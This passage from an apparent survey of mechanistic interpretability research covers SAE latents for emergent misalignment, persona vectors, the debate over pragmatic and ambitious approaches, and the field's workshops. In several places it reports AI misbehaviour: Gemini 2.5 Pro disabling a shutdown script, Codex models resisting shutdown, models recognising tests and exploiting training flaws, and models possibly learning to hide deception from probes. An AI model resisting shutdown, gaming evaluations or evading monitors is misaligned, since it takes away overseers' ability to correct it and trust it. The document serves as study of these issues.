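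This suggests that training GPT-4o on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant character, one of many characters the model learned from its original training text. Playing such a character makes bad advice more likely, so the training also strengthens the character's other behaviour. Some evidence for this doesn't require examining a model's internals. After OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Steering adds causal evidence and also works on models that don't write out their reasoning.

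The latent may also be useful as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the latent's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. Someone with access to the training data could also check it directly. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, though a reviewer may not recognise subtly wrong advice.

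The model could be repaired without the SAE. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues found SAEs quicker to work with than simpler methods for finding directions, but they were reporting their experience from one project and did not measure the difference. They also call the audit relatively easy, because they already knew the bad behaviour, had questions that triggered it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a short period of training.

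### Persona vectors

A developer who can name an unwanted trait may not need an SAE. *Persona vectors*, by Runjin Chen and others (2025), starts from a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The persona vector is the difference between the means of the two groups.

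Subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, without further training. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how strongly activations point along the vector. Other researchers have used the same procedure to build ten vectors for the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each end of every dimension, and combined them by adding and subtracting.

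The label on such a vector needs testing. One of the honesty vectors in *AuditBench*, also made by contrasting two groups of responses, produced false confessions. Prompting, the obvious black-box alternative for controlling a trait, beat every steering method in *AxBench*. A vector has a clearer advantage for monitoring, because it can track a trait that the model's instructions don't mention.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

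Safety researchers usually look for something they would recognise, such as deception. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) instead looked for ideas that people didn't yet have. It studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For each concept, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that met conditions based on the search and had as few non-zero entries as possible. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if examples of it helped another AI system choose better moves. They then used each remaining direction to select chess positions that illustrate its concept.

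Four leading grandmasters tested the result: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried the same number of new positions on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Converted from percentages, the scores are:

| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
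|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would chase it away. The grandmaster moved it straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop would end up. The detour loses nothing and draws the pawn forward, which weakens the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a player found the right move before studying but missed the right move in a new position afterwards.

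Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This improvement is encouraging, but the second set of positions may have been easier, and there was no control group. The players also learned from AlphaZero's moves, which anyone can see without examining the network's internals. The researchers used those internals to choose and group the positions. To measure how much this helped, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen in another way. In 2019, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already used AlphaZero's games to describe patterns in its play, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. A peer-reviewed version of the work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), argues that grandmasters can learn new concepts from the system.

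In biology, researchers have a simpler check because they can compare results with known facts. Goodfire and the Arc Institute found a latent in a genomics model that matches ribosomal RNA, a kind of sequence biologists already knew. The match is evidence that the SAE picks up real biology, but it is not a discovery, since biologists can find ribosomal RNA by comparing sequences directly.

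## Should the field seek full understanding or useful tools?

Most practical uses so far have needed only partial knowledge of the model. Google's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks without showing what Gemini does with those requests, and Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from classifying situations as tests, without fully understanding how it recognises them. Researchers disagree about whether more of their time should go to ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer networks completely or nearly so, or to pragmatic interpretability, which aims to be measurably useful on chosen tasks.

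### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. The team's main priority is for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to turn out well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years.

A typical project starts from a goal for future models, such as stopping them from acting differently when tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers pick a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that tracks the goal. For this goal, they might try to suppress the difference in a model that already behaves differently in tests. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal. But a proxy task can also mislead them.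 For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss any careful deception.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and building new ones only when these fail. In one investigation, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. This explanation may not hold for other models, because Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

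Researchers may follow their curiosity, but with a time limit. DeepMind's team aims for two weeks, after which it looks for a task that would confirm the finding. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. If the team can't find one, it usually moves on.

The team changed direction partly because recent models recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training, so researchers can now study behaviour that they could once only theorise about. The team was also disappointed with SAEs. In early 2024, it kept lowering their reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that he learned little in those months and far more from comparing SAEs with simpler methods on actual tasks.

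Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees about it. He used to think that interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. He doesn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either, and compares this to guaranteeing that a person will never betray you. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead" in his summary of the episode. The DeepMind post is less blunt. It doesn't rule out success and says only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with pragmatic work.

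The post's main example is steering Sonnet 4.5, where a vector from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAE features. Researchers could steer the model with only partial understanding, but they may need more to interpret a result such as Anthropic's ambiguous one on Opus 4.6. Resolving that ambiguity requires knowing what else the direction represents, or designing better behavioural tests.

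### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days with his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this matters most when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when researchers suspect it is hiding its aims.

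He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of carrying it over to new systems, or at least of predicting its failure.

Gao disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. All existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest metrics that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker metrics. Full understanding is therefore still far away, though progress on the strictest metrics would be easy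 to notice.

Gao compares the circuit for Mary and John with those in OpenAI's weight-sparse models as evidence of progress. The heads in the older circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which could teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, but he concedes that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

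One commenter on his post argues that ambitious work could eventually achieve more. If developers train a model until a deception probe stops firing, they may only teach it to hide deception from the probe, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct it directly. Another commenter doubts that the goal is coherent, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require accounting for the whole network to show that no other part changes the answer. This commenter doesn't see why researchers should call their work ambitious if they settle for well-supported answers that might be wrong.

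Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets a goal somewhere between these in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He considers a model's behaviour weak evidence about such problems, and compares relying on it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He would "bet strongly" that such a scan will be possible within 5–10 years, and Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

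Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He therefore called for more interpretability researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which he thought could gain a year or two. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

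### Discoveries nobody could have planned

The most upvoted kind of research plan may also be a poor guide to breakthroughs. A commenter on the DeepMind post, whom others in the thread call Richard, wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He worries that asking every project for a route to impact within ten years steers people away from such work. A commenter on *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* writes that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, but sees no comparable benefit from pragmatic work.

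Others replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that these steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem. One pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove the AI research that created the risk. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because few people remember the researchers whose years of undirected work led nowhere.

Google DeepMind concedes that the objection might be right, and reports that the team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. It wants some of the field to continue such work, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, but DeepMind itself finds it hard to tell whether too many researchers work on reverse-engineering. David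 Bau, an interpretability researcher, argued the opposing view at a NeurIPS workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field's situation to that of Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century.

### Two scoreboards

Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), arguing that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of both programmes. He distinguishes between judging research by what it teaches about a model and judging it by how much it improves a chosen metric. Pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying internals, but compare their results with those of prompting and other black-box methods that don't require it. If only the metric counts, the projects that survive are those that beat the black-box methods, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

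Yogesh uses natural language autoencoders as an example, arguing that they add little to mechanistic understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the explanation. Yogesh also argues that they may fail as monitors because they invent details. The criticism about understanding is fair, but the one about monitoring is too harsh, because in experiments, editing the explanations changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

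*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* had no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as of 8 June 2026, but the DeepMind post contains a partial answer to it. A proxy task can test understanding. For instance, if one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. A developer choosing a monitor also needs to know how it compares with simple baselines. The objection is stronger when a funder or manager uses the same comparison to decide which basic research should continue.

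Gerard Boxo argues that pragmatic tools only postpone the work of understanding. Someone can train a deception probe on a few examples without knowing how the model deceives. But to validate the probe, they need cases where they know whether the model was being deceptive, which its text may not show. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* therefore accepts probes for detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the text, but concludes that evaluating probes for hidden deception will require advances in either mechanistic interpretability or behavioural testing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which mostly supports DeepMind's approach, similarly asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal.

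### Can anyone compress a large network into an explanation?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious programme for a more basic reason. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, like weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict weather by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They suggest that if such an explanation existed, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. A summary would also lose the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

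*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its environment.

The comparison of file sizes is a weaker argument than it seems, because much of a language model's size may go towards storing facts. A library's catalogue system similarly takes only a page to explain, though the library holds millions of books. A network can also be easier to describe on one input than as a whole. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 2% of the subcomponents were enough to approximate the prediction for a token. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because someone looking for a hidden danger doesn't know in advance which subcomponents to examine.

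Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract. They call this a hypothesis, and it seems to fit modular addition better than factual recall. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to arguments that interpretability must fail in principle. It points out that engineers formally verify some complicated software, including versions of the Linux kernel, and that the practical question is whether researchers will develop good enough methods before dangerous models arrive.

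Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers took months to find parts of the model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also include saliency maps, which is odd because Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them. Chris Potts answers a similar charge in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, and another interpretability finding improved vision transformers.

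Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. In practice, this is close to the probes and steering vectors that Nanda's team favours. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly and added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

### What could settle the disagreement

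How far networks can be compressed is a factual question. A compact explanation of an existing model the size of GPT-2 that passed causal scrubbing would be strong evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott's position, especially if it predicted failures on unusual inputs. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model did predict such a failure, on a very small scale. Gao's position would look much weaker if the strictest scores were still zero after years of effort and much cheaper labour from research agents.

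Researchers can also test whether present methods will keep working. One commenter on the DeepMind post expects that models will become harder to expose when researchers choose the first words of their reply, because smarter models will recognise the trick. Researchers could train a current model to know about the trick and see whether white-box methods then do better. If simple probes and steering vectors also stopped working from one generation of models to the next, the case for deeper understanding would be stronger.

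The disagreement about time is partly about forecasts, and Anthropic's 2027 target makes one of them checkable. The fairest test would be a blind audit of models whose faults nobody had planted. Current evidence isn't encouraging, since no tool helped much on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, but its business depends on interpretability.

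Nanda's team made the best-documented change of position before 2026. Since then, the pursuit of full understanding and the pursuit of useful tools have overlapped more in practice. Anthropic, for example, published both a causal study of the J-space and natural language autoencoders, whose developers call them non-mechanistic. A 2026 workshop also took up the debate.

Even with better evidence, researchers would still disagree about what the research is for. Suppose everyone agreed that ambitious work had a 5% chance of producing near-guarantees within ten years, and pragmatic work an 80% chance of catching somewhat more faults. People who think moderately better detection could prevent a disaster would choose the pragmatic work, while people who think only near-guarantees would be enough might choose the ambitious work. A scientist who just wants to know how networks compute has a reason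 to continue in either case. DeepMind accepts that its safety goals matter less to such a scientist, but would still ask for falsifiable predictions.

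## How do workshops and online communities organise the work?

Until about 2023, two groups of researchers studied the internals of language models and mostly published in different places. One came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The other formed around AI safety and published mainly online. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the NLP side, trace much of the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to this split.

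### Two communities

NLP researchers began publishing focused analyses of how well neural networks handle grammar around 2016, before the transformer existed. Their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main academic society. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference. So when the Circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, NLP already had venues and reviewers for interpretability work, and its researchers had been arguing for several years about what a probe's accuracy proves.

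The safety group mostly didn't use any of this. Its members often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack channels, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because the findings might help others build more dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe think each group may have misread the other. Many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed, and people on the forums may have mistaken the researchers' absence for a lack of interest.

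The groups also had different names for closely related methods. The website of a 2024 workshop, run by people from both groups, lists "interchange interventions", "causal tracing" and "path patching" as kinds of activation patching. Someone who searched for only one of these terms could easily miss work published under the others.

That made it easy to credit the wrong people. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper that Kevin Meng and colleagues had published that year, although Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, each with colleagues, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not Meng's paper, which used it to edit facts in a model. When Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others published a method for reading and controlling a model's representations in 2023, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas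 joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that Zou and his colleagues had ignored about five years of related work.

Several popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Leaving out older papers affected who got credit, and it also meant that readers could miss the warnings in those papers. For example, someone who started reading in 2021 could repeat the mistakes that Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks were designed to catch.

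Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A broader one covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are cultural, with one covering work by the safety-minded community and the other covering all interpretability research. A paper that trains a linear probe but never intervenes on the model meets the second definition but not the first, and whether it meets the third depends on who wrote it.

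By 2024, many NLP researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe give reasons that include students needing advisers and funders needing people to fund. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had put millions of dollars into the research. The label was also easier to adopt because the two groups' methods had always been similar. NLP researchers remained more interested in linguistics and automata theory, while the newer group was more interested in circuits and in how models change during training.

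This history is a participants' account, written barely two years after the events, and it sorts papers by their authors' backgrounds and networks. It shows how the split looked from NLP more reliably than it shows how large the split was. But later developments fit its picture of two groups coming together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes once-scattered communities converging under the one name. Saphra is one of its authors, alongside Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, who helped organise the first workshop dedicated to the subject.

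### From Vienna to Seoul

That workshop took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The other organisers were Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin of UC Berkeley, Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Max Tegmark of MIT. One stated reason for holding the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was that industry and academia were working in "relatively disparate circles", each with slightly different notation and terms.

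The organisers accepted 93 papers of up to four or eight pages. The day consisted of short presentations, two poster sessions, a panel that included Saphra, and three invited talks, one of them by Chris Olah over video link. The $1,000 first prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. *InversionView*, on reading information from activations, won $500, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won $250. One of two honourable mentions went to a paper on the problems counterfactuals pose for interpreting networks, so the judges were willing to reward criticism of the field's methods. In the call for papers, the organisers had also invited negative results and asked where interpretability beats probes or fine-tuning in a fair comparison. The following March, Google DeepMind published disappointing results with SAEs that answered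 this question for one task.

The second workshop was at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego on 7 December 2025. Nanda and Geiger were organisers again, joined by Andy Arditi, Stefan Heimersheim, Anna Soligo, Andrew Lee, Martin Wattenberg and Sarah Wiegreffe, who was one of the two people who had described the divide (NeurIPS, 2025). The workshop accepted papers of four or nine pages on anything that uses a network's internal states to understand it, which is close to the broader technical definition (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). Olah spoke remotely again, and Sarah Schwettmann presented *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. The organisers counted more than 600 attendees.

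Getting a workshop accepted was harder at ICML 2026 in Seoul. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that the conference received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. One of the 44 was on mechanistic interpretability. Neu and Paquette, the two workshop chairs, made the whole selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They narrowed the list to about 70 proposals that they thought would all have made great workshops, then compared those on similar topics. They decided case by case whether to prefer a returning workshop to a new group, and admit that personal taste played a part.

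ICML scheduled the workshop for 10 July, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, while also making room for new methods. Their abstract is the proposal they wrote before the workshop, so it shows what they thought the field needed to debate but not how the debate went.

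This series has no successor of the same name at NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and none is called "Mechanistic Interpretability". Two come close:

- NeurIPS's *Interpretability as a Science* (2026), planned for Sydney on 11 December, is about rigorous foundations for understanding language models. Its organisers include Dhanya Sridhar and Hal Daumé.
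- NeurIPS's *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), planned for Atlanta on 12 December, is about finding new knowledge inside AI models, as the AlphaZero study tried to do for chess. Belinkov is one of its organisers.

Neither lists anyone from the Vienna committee. This is weak evidence of declining interest, since NeurIPS rejected more than three quarters of the valid proposals and the Seoul organisers may not have applied. The conference still covers the subject, but under narrower titles.

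### What a non-archival workshop does

All three workshops were open to unpublished work, and those in Vienna and Seoul were explicitly non-archival. A non-archival workshop doesn't publish its papers in formal proceedings, so authors can present a paper there and also submit it to a conference or journal, even at the same time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) set a submission deadline of 8 May and a decision date of 12 June, and welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS. A student with an early result could therefore present it in Seoul in July and hear objections while NeurIPS reviewers were still reading the paper.

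This suits a field where methods can be out of date within a year. It also gives negative results and half-finished ideas an audience. In Vienna, for example, Dan Braun and others presented a new way of training SAEs. Braun later turned to splitting weights instead of activations.

The drawback is that review is quick. BlackboxNLP, which publishes both archival and non-archival papers, allows noticeably more time in its 2026 timetable (ACL, 2026). The NeurIPS row in the table shows the suggested submission deadline and the mandatory decision deadline that NeurIPS (2026) set for all its workshops.

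| Meeting | Papers due | Decisions due | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 | 29 May | 23 June | 25 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026 | 8 May | 12 June | 35 |
| NeurIPS workshops, 2026 | 29 August | 29 September | 31 |
| BlackboxNLP, 2026 (direct submissions) | 17 July | 8 September | 53 |

NeurIPS acknowledges that every extra day for authors leaves one less for reviewers. It withdraws free tickets from workshops that miss its deadline for decisions and may cancel the workshops, so organisers have good reason to finish difficult reviews on time.

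At the Vienna workshop, authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names, and reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance. They didn't have to read the appendices, where papers in this field usually put the details of their experiments. The organisers of later workshops found reviewers partly through public appeals. Few reviewers working to a workshop timetable could rerun an experiment or try the controls that would expose a false result, such as repeating a probe on a network with random weights.

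Acceptance therefore shows little more than that reviewers found a paper worth discussing. An accepted paper may not even be preliminary work. The Vienna workshop turned away papers that a conference had already accepted, but the Seoul workshop invited papers from ICML's main programme. A reader who finds a paper on the 2026 list has to check whether it also went through full conference review.

### Meetings with other purposes

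BlackboxNLP is still the main specialist meeting for NLP researchers. In 2025 it accepted 28 full papers, according to BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, and ran the competition based on the MIB benchmark. Unlike an ordinary call for papers, a competition makes everyone work on the same tasks with the same scoring. For 2026 the organisers announced a Reproducibility Challenge. That should suit newcomers, because they can learn a method by repeating a published experiment, and their result is useful even if the original finding can't be reproduced.

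Until recently, few members of the safety-minded group submitted there, some of them put off by the ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed. BlackboxNLP's organisers also invited them to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in academic conferences didn't extend to the specialist NLP venues.

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) series is a regional meeting. David Bau, Max Tegmark and four others organised it, and its speakers have included researchers who have long worked in NLP.

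The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 was about putting interpretability research to use. Its list of topics included realistic ways to measure whether an insight makes a difference in production, and it also invited papers arguing that usefulness shouldn't be a goal. One contributed talk covered using probes to detect high-stakes conversations. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, a participant's account, reports that someone asked the closing panel how to interest other fields, given that outsiders often don't find interpretability useful. One panellist answered, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join. Students were joining without much persuasion, but that doesn't show that the research is useful to other fields.

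Other meetings aim to strengthen the field's theory. At EnCORE (2026), researchers met at UC San Diego from 25 to 27 February to discuss theoretical foundations, automated methods and the limits of explanations, partly to involve theoretical computer scientists. Mathematicians met at UCLA for five days from 31 August for IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), whose overview mentions that an untrained model can produce visually compelling explanations, the problem that led to random-network controls. These longer meetings leave more time to discuss disagreements over definitions than a single day of talks and posters does.

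Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025) aims to help researchers new to the field learn it quickly and use its techniques in their own applications. The presenters, including Ziyu Yao, followed a "Beginner's Roadmap" based on a survey of methods for transformers.

### Publishing between meetings

Much of the field's most influential work appeared online without going through a conference first. After Distill's Circuits thread ended, the researchers who had moved to Anthropic started their own online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper was an early instalment. Anthropic decides what appears there and when. The format allows very long papers with interactive diagrams, which suits attribution graphs with hundreds of nodes.

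A single publication can redirect the field within months. Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) led to what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a "flurry" of follow-up studies. EleutherAI, for example, soon released SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B and announced them in a tweet. NLP researchers had been studying sparse representations since at least 2018 without prompting a similar response. Anthropic's work probably had more influence partly because the company was prominent, and partly because it had applied the idea to a transformer and shown readers the features.

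No independent editor has decided whether the evidence is sufficient, which is a drawback for readers. Anthropic invited outside commentaries on its J-space paper, which helps, but it chose the commentators. Independent replication on open models is a better check, but it isn't always done.

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and post, so a newcomer can ask a question or publish a small experiment without an academic affiliation. The Alignment Forum restricts posting to approved members and shares its posts with LessWrong. Criticism appears in the comments under a post, often within days. Sam Marks's objections to Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs appeared this way, and someone who read only the post would have missed one of the best arguments about what those results meant. Nobody assigns reviewers, so a careful post by an unknown author may get no expert comments, while a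 popular one may get dozens.

Forum posts also let people who missed a meeting learn about its results. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* summarises a week of talks from an April 2026 workshop, whose organisers want to use methods from physics to obtain statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail. Such a summary is quick and free to read, but it is one participant's selection and openly includes personal takeaways.

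Work in the field is published in so many ways that readers need help telling them apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* marks representative works in one colour if they are formally published and in another if they haven't been peer reviewed. It also notes recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. The colour coding is sensible, but it shows only where a work appeared. Some of the field's best-tested results still haven't been peer reviewed, and many weak probing studies passed peer review.

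### Training and shared tools

People who want to do research often enter the field through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Scholars work with an experienced mentor, and the summer 2024 cohort spent ten weeks in Berkeley researching topics that included interpretability, evaluations and governance. Newcomers get a supervised project and a place in a professional network, which a forum can't provide. They also pick up their mentors' reading lists and habits, which is probably one reason the two communities stayed distinct for so long.

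ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering, teaches the skills people need before starting a project. Its coding exercises are online, so people can work through them without a place on the course. The organisers of the Vienna workshop gave the ARENA materials as an example of the tutorials they wanted authors to submit. They thought beginner-friendly materials and easy-to-use software were a significant cause of the field's rapid growth.

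The software matters because most experiments need the same few operations. Activation patching, for example, is slow to code from scratch and easy to get wrong. TransformerLens, which Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, reduces it to a few lines of code for many open language models. Beginners can use the library to repeat the basic experiments on induction heads or on the sentences about Mary and John. The Vienna organisers planned a hands-on session with it.

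nnsight offers similar operations for a wider range of networks. It also connects to NDIF, a service that runs large open models on its own hardware and returns the results, so a student with a laptop can experiment on a model that would never fit on it. A talk in ICML's interpretability programme presented the two together. Neither tool helps with closed models.

Neuronpedia requires the least technical skill. Someone who has never written code can use it in a browser to look up an SAE latent, read the passages that activate it and judge whether the automatic label fits, or to make an attribution graph for their own prompt. The training programme MATS reports that one of its summer 2024 scholars co-founded Decode Research, which develops the site. For people who write code, the 2026 survey comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

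Shared tools make it much easier to repeat other people's experiments, but they also lead people to use the same few models and dictionaries. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, for example, share a random seed, so if two teams find the same latent in them, one team would still have to train a new SAE with a different seed to find out whether the latent depends on the seed.

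## How is the work organised in Japan?

Researchers in Japan present much of their interpretability work at two general conferences, the annual meetings of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) and the Association for Natural Language Processing. They also meet in study groups and post their slides online. Many of them belong to two or three institutions, so the same names recur from one meeting to the next.

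### A session in Osaka

For an organised session at the JSAI conference, a few researchers propose a theme and gather papers on it, as they might for a small workshop. Authors can request a session when they submit, but the programme committee makes the final decision, according to JSAI's *2026年度 人工知能学会 全国大会（第40回）* (2025), the announcement of the 2026 conference. The conference has formal proceedings, unlike the non-archival workshops in Vienna and Seoul. JSAI (2025) put that year's papers on J-STAGE, an online platform for Japanese journals and proceedings, about a month after the meeting.

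Session OS-32, "Mechanistic Interpretability", ran for 100 minutes on 29 May 2025 in Osaka. Its organisers were Ryota Takatsuki of the AI Alignment Network and the University of Tokyo, Gouki Minegishi of the University of Tokyo, Yosuke Miyanishi of the internet company CyberAgent and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Yu Takagi of the National Institute of Informatics (NII). The session's programme, JSAI's *OS-32* (2025), lists five talks, four of which have an organiser among their authors.

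The first talk surveyed the field. The second was about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads explain part of this ability, but they only copy, so they can't explain how a model completes "Japan: Tokyo, France: Paris, Italy:" with "Rome", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals.

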